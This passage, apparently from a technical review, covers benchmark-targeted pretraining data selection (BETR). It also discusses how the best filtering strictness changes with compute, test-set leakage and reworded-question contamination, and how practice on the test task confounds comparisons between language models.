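Comparing billions of pages with every example would take too much compute, so the team trained a fastText classifier to tell the top 10% of the sample from the rest and used it to score the whole pool. By default, they kept the highest-scoring pages until they had 10% of the pool's tokens, although the best share depends on the training budget.

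Mizrahi and colleagues tried a simpler approach, training the classifier to tell benchmark questions from web pages. The classifier was right 99.5% of the time, but a model trained on the pages it selected averaged 59.7% on Core, compared with 62.3% for BETR, whose classifier was right 75.6% of the time. They suggest that BETR's harder task leads its classifier to learn more useful features. A classifier can recognise a benchmark question from its format alone, but format helps much less in telling one web page from another.

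### Best rank or average rank

Suppose there are only two benchmark questions. Page A ranks 1st for one and 100th for the other, while page B ranks 8th for both. If a page at rank r scores log₂(1/r), rank 1 scores 0 and worse ranks score lower.

| Page | Ranks | Values | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 100 | 0 and −6.64 | −3.32 | 0 |
| B | 8 and 8 | −3 and −3 | −3 | −3 |

Using the mean puts page B first because it is fairly relevant to both questions. Page A comes first if the maximum is used instead, since it is the best match for one question and its poor rank for the other doesn't count.

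Ranking pages by maximum relevance worked much better than ranking them by average relevance. In trials with 6.7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens, the maximum gave an average Core score of 62.2%, and the average gave 58.2%. The gap is far too large to be luck, since ten runs of one setup had a standard deviation of 0.24 points. Unfiltered text scored 56.0%, and DCLM-Baseline, which is filtered with a quality classifier, scored 61.0%. Targeting the benchmarks therefore beat a good quality classifier only when pages were ranked by maximum relevance.

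Averaging probably fails because a page's average similarity to many questions is much the same as its similarity to an average question. An average of a physics problem and a question about a pop singer describes neither well. Other trials support this explanation. When the team replaced the separate examples with one average for each benchmark, the Core score fell to 59.5%. With a single average for all the benchmarks, it fell to 58.3%, almost the same as with the averaging rule.

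*OPUS* describes a later method that also scores a page by its closest match, but uses similarity instead of rank. Similarities tend to be higher for questions worded like web pages, so pages matching those questions could make up most of the selected text. Ranking avoids this because exactly one page ranks first for each question.

To reach the top 10% of the sample, a page had to be among the 200 or so closest pages, out of 10 million, to at least one question. The best-ranked pages typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to their closest question, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, so the selected pages were not near-copies of the questions.

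Reproducing the ranking more accurately did not help either. A language model with 302 million parameters predicted which pages were in the top 10% with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for fastText, but filtering the pool with it gave a slightly lower Core score, 61.6% against 62.2%. The difference is small enough to be chance, and Mizrahi and colleagues have no explanation for why the extra accuracy did not help. Similarity to a question is a proxy for what a model can learn from a page, so measuring similarity more accurately does not necessarily select better training text.

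### Gains on the targeted benchmarks

To see whether the gains last as models grow, Mizrahi and colleagues trained more than 500 models on 11 datasets, using between about 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOPs. For each dataset and benchmark, they fitted a formula for the model's prediction error on the correct answers:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols on the right are fitted constants. A second, S-shaped curve converts the error into accuracy. Together, the two curves predict how accurate a model would be if a given amount of computation were divided optimally between model size and data.

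The team used these predictions to calculate compute multipliers. A multiplier of 2 over another dataset means the other dataset needs twice as much computation to reach the same accuracy. With DCLM-RefinedWeb, a lightly filtered pool of 24 trillion tokens, BETR aimed at Core had a multiplier of 1.8 over DCLM-Baseline. With Nemotron-CC, a pool of 6.3 trillion tokens that includes 1.9 trillion tokens of text rephrased by language models, it had a multiplier of 2.5 over DCLM's method and 2.8 over the pool's own high-quality selection. Over unfiltered text, the multiplier was 4.7 in both pools.

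The advantage also held in a longer run, with 6.7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb. BETR scored 66.5% on Core, DCLM-Baseline 64.8% and unfiltered text 63.3%, so BETR's gain over unfiltered text was about twice DCLM-Baseline's. BETR had the highest score on every Core benchmark except MMLU, where it was half a point behind DCLM-Baseline, well within the noise. The comparison is probably fair to DCLM-Baseline, because Jeffrey Li and Alex Fang, the first two names on the paper that introduced it, also worked on BETR.

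The Core benchmarks' training questions were the targets, and Core scores also guided the choice of scoring rule and embedding model. The differences between scoring rules were so large that choosing the best one can't have exaggerated the gains much. But because of these choices, Core is not a completely independent test even for the models that were aimed at the Noncore benchmarks and scored 65.0% on Core in the longer run.

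### Why some benchmarks gain more than others

With Nemotron-CC, BETR's compute multiplier over unfiltered text ranges from 1.8 for WinoGrande to 10.4 for ARC-Easy. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that targeting works best when the useful information is concentrated in particular documents. For a school science test like ARC-Easy, a filter can find pages about photosynthesis. WinoGrande asks who or what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, and a model can practice that on almost any well-written text, so targeting helps less.

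This explanation fits the two extremes, but TriviaQA also tests knowledge and its multiplier is only 3.6. Comparing the gains from targeting with those from longer training helps explain why. The accuracies in this table come from DCLM-RefinedWeb.

| Benchmark | Unfiltered, 140 billion tokens | BETR, 140 billion tokens | Unfiltered, 1.4 trillion tokens | Multiplier, DCLM-RefinedWeb | Multiplier, Nemotron-CC |
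|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 72.3 | 79.7 | 77.8 | 17.9 | 10.4 |
| PIQA | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| HellaSwag | 56.1 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| TriviaQA | 33.7 | 40.4 | 43.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| WinoGrande | 68.4 | 71.0 | 73.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Targeting raised accuracy by 6.7 points on TriviaQA and 7.4 points on ARC-Easy, while training on ten times as much unfiltered text raised it by 10.1 points on TriviaQA but only 5.5 on ARC-Easy. A compute multiplier measures how much extra computation would produce the same gain as targeting, so it is highest for benchmarks that improve little with extra computation. The wide range of multipliers therefore partly reflects how quickly each benchmark improves with ordinary training. WinoGrande has a low multiplier mainly because targeting raised its accuracy by only 2.6 points.

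### One benchmark or several

Mizrahi and colleagues also aimed BETR at each Core benchmark separately, producing ten specialised models. Each had the best score on its own target, or was within noise of the best, though many did worse on unrelated tasks. The specialised models averaged 65.0% on their own targets, compared with 62.3% for a single model aimed at all ten benchmarks and 56.0% for one trained on unfiltered text. The single model therefore achieved about 70% of the specialised models' gain over unfiltered text, probably because much of the training text is useful for several benchmarks.

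When pages are selected for several benchmarks at once, the score on each benchmark drops less if the others favor similar pages. The ARC-Easy score was 81.1% when it was the only target and 79.7% when it was one of ten, which makes sense because SciQ and ARC-Challenge favor similar pages. The TriviaQA score dropped from 48.8% to 40.4%. With MMLU as the only target, BETR reached 53.0% on it, while DCLM-Baseline reached 52.8% without using MMLU's questions. The explanations and instructions that Li and colleagues chose as good examples for DCLM-Baseline seem to work about as well for MMLU as its own questions do.

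Another team had less success aiming BETR at several benchmarks at once. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* compares BETR with a new method that matches pages to questions by the neurons they activate in a language model. The team trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens. Averaged over six benchmarks, BETR beat random selection by 3.9 points when aimed at one benchmark at a time, but scored 0.5 points below random selection when aimed at all six together.

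The way the team combined the targets may explain much of this. For each of the six benchmarks, it selected the closest 5 billion tokens, or 3.3% of its pool, and then mixed the six sets without removing duplicates. Mizrahi and colleagues had instead put all the questions into one ranking. But the neuron-based method gained 2.7 to 3.6 points with the same mixing, so mixing can't be the only problem. The team was also testing BETR against its own method, so it had less reason to tune BETR.

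A much simpler filter can match BETR on its own targets. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, built one that uses only word frequencies. It measures how well the vocabulary of the training text fits that of the benchmarks by

−Σ Q(w) log P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of word w in the benchmarks, P(w) is its share in the training text, and the sum runs over all the words in the benchmarks. A lower value means a closer fit. The filter drops the pages that raise this value most and keeps 20% of the documents.

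With 1.3-billion-parameter models, the word filter raised average accuracy on seven targeted benchmarks by 2.7 points when selecting from FineWeb-Edu and by about 4 points when selecting from DCLM's data. When Kim and colleagues aimed BETR at the same seven benchmarks, it also improved on random selection, though it did somewhat worse on other tasks. BETR scored below the word filter in three of four comparisons.

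On many of these benchmarks, a model's answer is the option it finds most probable, so it may score higher partly because it has seen more of the words that the benchmark uses. That can't explain all of BETR's advantage, because BETR did better in the fourth comparison even though its pages matched the benchmarks' vocabulary less closely than the word filter's did. But the word filter succeeded while ignoring word order, which shows that a score can rise for reasons that have little to do with reasoning.

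### What the leakage checks can detect

A method that looks for pages resembling benchmark questions might find the test questions, so Mizrahi and colleagues searched DCLM-RefinedWeb for runs of 8 to 13 words that also appear in the Core test sets. They cut out each match with up to 200 characters on either side, and discarded any page that these cuts split more than ten times. They left Nemotron-CC unchanged because this kind of search misses rephrased questions.

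Aiming BETR at the test questions instead of the training questions changed the average Core score by at most 0.2 points, and so did leaving the matching text in the pool. Differences that small are within the noise. Leaked text could therefore still have added up to about 0.9 points, but BETR's lead over unfiltered text in these trials was 6.3 points.

Leakage is harder to rule out as a partial cause of BETR's 1.3-point lead over DCLM-Baseline. But Godey and colleagues found that DCLM's classifier also gives leaked questions very high scores, so any left in the pool would probably have helped both methods. In a similar check on their word filter, Kim and colleagues removed documents that overlapped with the benchmarks, selected again and retrained. The filter's gain fell from 4.1 points to 3.4.

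Searches like these miss reworded and translated questions, as the developers of a group of open-source models note in *K2-Horizon* (2026). In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for texts that pose or solve the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one such text for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems. The matching method that GPT-3's developers used, on which BETR's clean-up is based, would have removed only 0.1% of the reworded texts for MBPP and 6.1% for CodeForces.

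Training on reworded questions can also improve a model's accuracy on other questions from the same benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a related test, did not improve, but the model scored close to chance on it, so a real gain might not have shown. After similar training on MBPP, a programming test, accuracy on HumanEval, another programming test, rose from 55% to 67%.

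The comparison between training and test questions can't detect this effect in BETR. If the pool contains reworded versions of a benchmark's training questions, BETR will tend to select them, and they may help with the test questions as much as reworded test questions would. Both versions of BETR would then score about the same, as they did. The matching scores show that BETR doesn't depend on seeing particular test questions, but a model could still have learned the question writers' habits as well as the benchmark's subject.

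The number of reworded benchmark questions that BETR selects is unknown. Its pages are only moderately similar to the benchmark questions, which suggests that most of them are not reworded questions. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that small amounts of further training on texts that were merely similar to the test questions brought little or no benefit, so a few reworded questions could have a disproportionate effect. They recommend testing every model on a related benchmark as well as the target, since a gain on the target alone suggests that the model has learned little beyond that benchmark.

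## How the best amount of filtering changes with compute

BETR keeps 10% of the pool by default, but the share that produces the best model depends on the amount of training compute. A small model trained briefly trains on little text, so it does best if nearly all of that text is relevant. A large model trained for a long time can run out of relevant text, and it can also learn from pages that a strict filter would discard.

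### Capacity and repetition

Junk data uses up some of a small model's limited capacity. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a simple linear model that has room for only some of several unrelated tasks. The model reduces its error most by learning the tasks with the greatest weight, which depends on how common each task is and how much it affects the output. Suppose a pool contains two useful tasks with weights of 3 and 1, and a junk task with a weight of 2. A model with room for two tasks learns the first useful task and the junk. Filtering out the junk lets it learn both useful tasks. A model with room for three tasks can learn both useful tasks without the filter, so filtering doesn't help it.

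Strict filtering also forces a long training run to repeat text. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC is only 630 billion tokens, while developers often train production models on 15 trillion or more, which would take 24 passes. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, use a formula from earlier work for the value of repeated text. Reading U tokens r times is worth as much as reading

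U × (1 + k(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/k)))

fresh tokens, where k is a fitted constant. The first few passes count almost in full, but the total can never exceed (1 + k)U.

For example, if k = 10, the top 10% of Nemotron-CC is equivalent to 6.3 trillion fresh tokens in a run of 15 trillion tokens. The whole pool, read 2.4 times, is equivalent to 14.4 trillion. The filtered text is therefore the better choice only if its tokens are at least 2.3 times as useful as those in the whole pool. In a run of 600 billion tokens, neither dataset repeats, so the filtered text is the better choice if its tokens are even slightly more useful.

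Sedova and colleagues observed that the best filter became less strict as training went on. They mixed ordinary web text with a high-quality set, which was the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of pages as ranked by DCLM's classifier, and measured the loss on the classifier's own examples of good text. The top 5% worked best in short runs, but the top 10% overtook it after about 5 billion training tokens. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%.

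Repeating training data does more harm in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, than in ordinary ones. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that an ordinary model with 80 million parameters could be trained on the same data eight times with little harm. For mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters, harm began at four. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that when the amount of training data is fixed, the best number of repetitions falls as models grow.

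### BETR's rule

Repetition can't be the only reason to loosen a filter, because the best filtering rate for BETR changed even when models read their data just once. Mizrahi and colleagues aimed BETR at Core and trained models on the top 3%, 10% and 30% of Nemotron-CC, and on the whole pool. They then used the same kind of fitted curves as for the compute multipliers to compare the four shares at different budgets. The best share to keep followed the rule

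F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where F is the percentage of tokens kept and C is the training computation in FLOPs. Sixteen times as much computation therefore doubles the share.

| Training computation (FLOPs) | Share given by the rule | Best of the four tested shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4% | 3% |
| 10²² | 13% | 10% |
| 10²³ | 22% | 30% |

The rule matches the tested shares about as closely as four options allow. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 3% and 10% is 5.5%, which the rule reaches at about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The midpoint between 10% and 30% is 17%, which it reaches at about 3.5 × 10²² FLOPs. The largest models behind the fitted curves used about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so the change from 3% to 10% lies within the range of the experiments, but the preference for 30% at 10²³ FLOPs is an extrapolation.

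If the rule is extended further, the share of data to keep reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and an impossible 225% at 10²⁷. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for the largest training runs, so developers who followed the rule literally would already have stopped filtering Nemotron-CC for their largest models. Mizrahi and colleagues do not recommend this. They chose a power law because it was simple and fitted their results, and they note that an S-shaped curve might work better near 100%, which is far beyond the scale of their experiments.

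The rule also assumes unlimited data. In these experiments, the compute-optimal ratio was about 10 to 12 training tokens per parameter. At 12 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁵ FLOPs needs about 4.5 trillion tokens, which is all the text the rule would keep from Nemotron-CC. A larger run would have to repeat text, and the rule would no longer apply.

Results from the other pool, DCLM-RefinedWeb, show how uncertain the extrapolation is. The rule for that pool was F = 6 × 10⁻³ × C^0.14. Both rules give about 4% at 10²⁰ FLOPs, but the second gives only 10% at 10²³ and does not reach 100% until about 1.4 × 10³⁰. The two rules therefore differ by a factor of more than 30,000 in the compute at which filtering should end.

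Model size seems to matter more than the length of training. When Mizrahi and colleagues fixed the model at 6.6 billion parameters and varied only the number of training tokens, D, the best share grew as D^0.13. In the main experiments, model size and data both grew roughly as the square root of compute. If each affects the best share through its own power law, the exponent for model size must be about 0.37 to give the overall exponent of 0.25. Doubling the model's size would then raise the best share by 29%, compared with 9% for doubling the data. This fits the idea that large models have the capacity to absorb worse text.

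*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports a similar test with quality classifiers and finds no clear trend after accounting for noise. The researchers suggest that the results differ because BETR's rely on extrapolation. That objection is fair for the 30% figure but weaker for the change from 3% to 10%. Their own test may also have been too small to show a trend. The training setups they list range from about 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and over that range the BETR rule rises only from 2% to 7%.

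### Training on unfiltered Common Crawl

Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset would give the lowest loss with unlimited compute. They could not train on all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's Common Crawl pool, so they took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, often for many passes over the data. For the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with the output of five filters.

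| Text | Share of tokens left | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 670 million |
| Pages with at least two very common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Pages without too much repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Pages classified as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

The loss was averaged over three other collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, whose text was written by a language model. All three are much cleaner than raw Common Crawl, so the unfiltered text had no advantage from resembling the test data.

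With the 15-million-parameter model, unfiltered text did worse than text from the four looser filters and seemed unlikely ever to catch up. With models of 330 million parameters or more, unfiltered text did better than text from any of the five filters after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text.

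Because 14 million tokens might be too little text for any large model, however good the text is, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left. Unfiltered text still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training, but the filtered set was less than a sixth of the size of the unfiltered one. The experiment shows that a large amount of poor text can be more useful than a small amount of good text, which is the choice a developer faces with a fixed pool. It doesn't explain the decline in Gao's 2021 experiment, where every model had the same amount of text.

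Jha and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that models trained on unfiltered text read once did better than models trained on DCLM-Baseline text read 32 times. When both kinds of text were repeated equally often, however, a higher share of filtered text gave a lower loss. Jha and colleagues expect an intermediate filter to beat both extremes. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, also expect the small size of heavily filtered datasets to become a constraint as compute budgets grow. According to Mohri and colleagues, that work found that repeating good data can still beat using more loosely filtered data when compute is limited.

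### Shuffled words and random letters

Mohri and colleagues added artificial junk to the 670-million-token sample to find out how much a model can tolerate. One kind was random text, built from 10,000 made-up words of three to eight random letters. The other was real pages from outside the sample with their words shuffled. The most extreme test used eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text.

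Random text and shuffled pages both made the 15-million-parameter model worse. With larger models, the harm from random text shrank, and shuffled pages became helpful. At 330 million parameters, every mixture with shuffled pages except the most extreme one beat the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, so a model can learn that "France" and "Paris" are connected even from a scrambled sentence about capital cities.

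Shuffled pages probably help only when good text is scarce. The model had already trained on the ordinary pages many times, so even scrambled versions of new pages added information. The random text is a better test of whether junk does harm, because it contains almost no information, and large models largely learned to ignore it. The one lasting harm from shuffled text was that the model became worse at predicting the first word of a document, where it had no earlier words to show whether the document was shuffled.

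False statements are harder to ignore than gibberish because they look like good text. Mohri and colleagues analyse this with a simplified model that answers a question by a weighted vote among similar training examples. Let p be the share of the vote that is correct before filtering, w the fraction of wrong examples the filter keeps, and c the fraction of correct ones it keeps. Filtering reduces the loss by

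−log(p + (1 − p)w/c)

If 60% of the vote is correct, a perfect filter reduces the loss by 0.51. If 93% is correct, a perfect filter reduces it by only 0.07. At 93%, a filter that keeps wrong examples twice as often as correct ones raises the loss by 0.07. A very strict filter can raise the loss in this way when it removes most of the relevant pages.

To estimate how often Common Crawl is wrong, the team searched it for keywords from MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini judge the pages. For astronomy questions, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it, or about 93% in support. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least ten to one in all four subjects. The search covered only these four subjects, which have distinctive vocabulary, so it provides little evidence about topics where false claims are common.

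### The projection to 10³⁰ FLOPs

Unfiltered text becomes harder to justify as the pool grows, because even a strict filter then leaves plenty of text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample to beat the best result from RefinedWeb's rules, about three passes over 2 billion tokens, and about ten over 10 billion. A pool 15 times larger thus required about 150 times as much training. With an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text eventually outperformed filtered text on the smallest sample but never did on the largest.

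Mohri and colleagues extended this pattern to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes over the pool. Under both assumptions, they estimated that unfiltered text starts to beat text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules near 10³⁰ FLOPs. That would mean a model with about 17 trillion parameters reading the pool 42 times under the first assumption, or a model with about 170 trillion parameters under the second.

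In *Updates, April 2026*, Colin Raffel (2026) praises the experiments but draws the opposite lesson. Raffel, who helped build FineWeb, estimates that such a run would take a few hundred years on 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The true threshold may be much higher, because larger web crawls and rephrased text would enlarge the pool. Raffel concludes that filtering matters at any realistic budget, especially for small models.

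Mohri and colleagues agree that filtering remains important when computation is limited. They consider 10³⁰ FLOPs less remote, citing a forecast of 10²⁹-FLOP training runs by 2030. Raffel's cluster would need decades for a run of that size, so the forecast assumes far more hardware. Raffel is right that the projection gives developers no reason to abandon filters now. But the projection compares only RefinedWeb's rules with no filter, and a somewhat looser filter could become the best choice much sooner.

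### Why the two projections differ

The BETR rule for Nemotron-CC reaches 100% at a budget about 25,000 times smaller than the one Mohri and colleagues project. Much of the gap probably arises because the two studies mean different things by "unfiltered". Nemotron-CC's text had already been cleaned, whereas the Common Crawl pool is 38 times larger and less than a third of it passes the English filter. The rule for DCLM-RefinedWeb reaches 100% close to 10³⁰, but the match with Mohri and colleagues' projection is a coincidence, because keeping all of that pool still means applying RefinedWeb's rules and nothing stricter. In the other study, that is the option unfiltered text has to outperform.

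The studies also differ in how scarce text is. Models in the BETR experiments read their data once, so a strict filter never forced them to repeat text. In the other study, a single pass over the smallest sample by the 1-billion-parameter model, about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, was enough for unfiltered text to beat RefinedWeb's rules. At the same budget, the BETR rule would keep less than 2% of Nemotron-CC. The best filter therefore depends on the compute available per token in the pool, so a rule based on compute alone cannot transfer to a pool of a different size.

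Mizrahi and colleagues measured accuracy on the benchmarks their filter targeted, while Mohri and colleagues mainly measured loss on general text. Looser filters tend to do better when judged by loss, as they did with several of the good sets in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. This difference in measures should have made the 10³⁰ estimate lower, so it can't explain why that estimate is the higher of the two.

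Text loss is also a proxy, because it averages over every token, and most tokens are ordinary words that are little evidence of whether a model can solve a problem. Mohri and colleagues therefore also tested their models on PIQA, ARC-Easy and SIQA, three benchmarks easy enough for small models to score above chance on. The results were much noisier but showed roughly the same trend, with unfiltered text doing better as models and training grew. These benchmarks leave out mathematics, programming and specialist knowledge, so the evidence that unfiltered text produces broader capability is still weak.

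### Selection pressure at larger scale

Flaws in a page score affect the training data less when the filter is looser. If scores are normally distributed, the top 3% of pages score on average 2.3 standard deviations above the pool's mean, compared with 1.8 for the top 10% and 1.2 for the top 30%. The quantilizer's worst-case limit on overrating is ten times lower at 30% than at 3%. So if the developer loosens the filter as the compute budget grows, a score that slightly favours quiz-like pages will distort a large model's training data less than a small model's.

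But Mizrahi and colleagues fitted their rule for the filtering rate to accuracy on Core, the same benchmarks used to rank the pages. The best rate for Core may be too strict for broad capability, just as the best share of benchmark text in the fixed-budget example was higher for the benchmark than for breadth. Fitting the same curve to accuracy on held-out tasks would show how large the difference is.

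The best rate also depends on which abilities the benchmark tests. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) reports that strict filters, which require a page to meet several criteria, work best for reasoning and coding, while broader filters preserve more factual knowledge. A developer who tunes the filter on programming tests will therefore probably discard facts those tests do not measure. The paper suggests using broad filters while a model is building up knowledge and stricter ones in a later stage focused on reasoning.

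A filter chosen using small trial runs can be too strict for the final model, just as small runs can mislead a search for the best mixture. If a developer found the best rate at 10²⁰ FLOPs and used it at 10²³, the final model would train on the top 4% of the pool, but the rule for Nemotron-CC recommends the top 22%. Testing several rates at two or three compute budgets would show whether the best rate rises or falls as compute grows.

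As compute grows, strict filtering is likely to remain the best choice longest for small models, which developers often train on far more text than the compute-optimal amount because small models are cheaper to run. For a 6.6-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the general rule for Nemotron-CC recommends keeping 35% of the dataset, but the rule fitted to models of that size recommends only 13%. Keeping 13% would leave about 800 billion tokens, which the model would have to read 18 times, and neither rule accounts for the effects of repetition.

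## Comparing models whose data was chosen with the test in mind

Trial runs that compare two filters differ only in their data, but someone choosing between finished models has no such control. Companies select their training data in different ways, often using the same benchmarks that buyers consult, and most do not publish the data. A model that leads on MMLU may therefore be more capable, or only better prepared for that kind of test.

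Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to separate the two. They define training on the test task broadly enough that any model trained on FineWeb or DCLM-Baseline has done some of it.

### Older and newer models at equal compute

The team tested 56 base models (models without later training as chatbots), ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to describe practices that amount to training on the test task around then. For example, Alibaba included instructions and answers in the pretraining text for its Qwen models, and the makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their sources to look more like question answering. The findings did not change when the team used September 2023 or January 2024 as the dividing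 date.

Models also differ in how much computation went into them, so the team fitted the formula

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the accuracy expected from guessing, and ε is noise. c is the point where models begin to beat guessing, and α is the rate at which accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

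The team then fine-tuned every model on the same task data and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematical problems with answers. Older models improved a great deal, some from the level of guessing, while newer models gained little. The newer models' lead disappeared on both benchmarks. On MMLU they scored half a point lower than the older models, well within the margin of error.

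Fine-tuning the models equally also changed their rankings. On GSM8K, models moved by 7.7 places on average, and one moved by 21. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 family looked far superior to the Pythia family, which was trained on the Pile and had no model that did better than guessing on either benchmark. Afterwards, accuracy rose with compute in much the same way in both families. The apparent progress since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of compute shrank by a factor of six.

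### Practice and format

To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created a lead themselves. They fine-tuned copies of older models on the task data and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by slightly more than the newer models had. When the team then fine-tuned both groups further, the lead vanished. Training on task data can therefore produce a lead as large as the newer models had, and equal fine-tuning can remove a lead known to come from such training. But a real improvement in ability might have produced a lead of the same size, so this check can't establish what caused the newer models' lead.

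Changing the question format gives more direct evidence. In MMLU's usual format, the prompt lists four options labelled A to D, and the model picks a letter. ARC and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, in which the prompt contains only the question and the evaluator takes the answer text to which the model assigns the highest probability. The team tested all three benchmarks both ways.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead, cloze format | Lead, lettered options | Lead, lettered options after equal fine-tuning |
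|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Not significant | 7 points | Not significant |
| ARC-Challenge | Not significant | Similar to MMLU | Not significant |
| HellaSwag | Not significant | Similar to MMLU | Not significant |

Skill at the lettered format is a more likely explanation for the newer models' higher scores on it than memorisation of leaked answers. Both formats use the same questions and correct answers, so if the newer models had memorised the answers, they should also have assigned the correct text a higher probability in the cloze format, and they did not do better there. A leaked copy might include the letters, so that a model memorises "B" and not the answer itself, but then practice on other questions would not have let the older models catch up.

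Small models often lack that skill. They tend to choose A whatever the question, which earns about 25% however much they know. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model learned to produce facts in different formats during pretraining. The model could complete a sentence with a fact after about 70,000 training steps, but it could pick the fact from a list of options only after about 99,000. Between those points, a lettered test would have understated what the model knew.

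Results on two newer benchmarks are also evidence against memorisation. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, added GPQA and MuSR to its leaderboard partly because leaks seemed unlikely, since access to GPQA's science questions is restricted and MuSR was still new. At equal compute, newer models scored higher on both, but after fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions the difference was at most 0.2 points.

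### What a score measures

A benchmark score reflects both a model's ability and its preparation for the test. A model may be good at chemistry but do badly on a multiple-choice chemistry test because its training data contained few multiple-choice questions. Preparation is useful to someone who needs such questions answered, but it may not help when the task looks different.

The same mixture affects comparisons between datasets. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that "higher quality" pretraining data may produce better scores largely because it contains more text resembling the test task, citing DCLM-Baseline as an example. They did not test this by training models on different datasets. A developer could test it by fine-tuning the trial models for two datasets on the same practice questions and checking how much of the difference in scores remains.

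Small trial runs are especially vulnerable. With lettered options, the older models scored near chance on MMLU until about 10²² FLOPs of training compute. After practising on 64,000 questions, they began to score above chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A developer who uses lettered questions to compare datasets, with models too small to score above chance without practice, will mostly learn which dataset teaches the format soonest. The cloze format avoids much of this problem because small models' scores on it rise more smoothly with compute.

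### Could fine-tuning hide real differences?

The causal claim is that newer models lead because they have had more practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues express it as

A = f(C) + ψN + γT + η + ε

where f(C) is the effect of compute, η is a constant, T is the amount of training on the test task, which nobody can observe, and γ is the benefit of each unit of it. Any advantage of newer models that does not come from compute or practice is ψ. Fine-tuning is meant to give every model the same T, so whatever lead remains is an estimate of ψ.

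The newer models' estimated lead was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The 95% intervals run from about −2 to +1.4 points on MMLU and from about −6 to +6 on GSM8K. Any real lead on MMLU is therefore likely to be small, but the newer models could have a real advantage in mathematics nearly a third as large as their original lead, and this experiment might have missed it.

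Newer models start with more practice, so fine-tuning equalises T only if practice eventually stops helping and every model reaches that point. This assumption looks the most fragile, but if it were false, the comparison still could not hide a real advantage in the newer models. If extra practice still helped, they would keep a lead after fine-tuning even with no greater ability. They kept no lead, so in that case their underlying ability would have to be slightly lower than the older models'.

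More seriously, fine-tuning may harm newer models. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that very long pretraining, now common for small models, can make a model adapt worse. Several newer models here, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, showed signs of this when they lost accuracy under the standard settings, so the team cut their learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) to a tenth. The team then reran the MMLU comparison, using the best of five learning rates for each newer model and the original rates for the older models. The difference moved from half a point against the newer models to half a point in their favour. Poor settings therefore can't be concealing a large advantage for newer models on MMLU, though the team did not report the same check for GSM8K.

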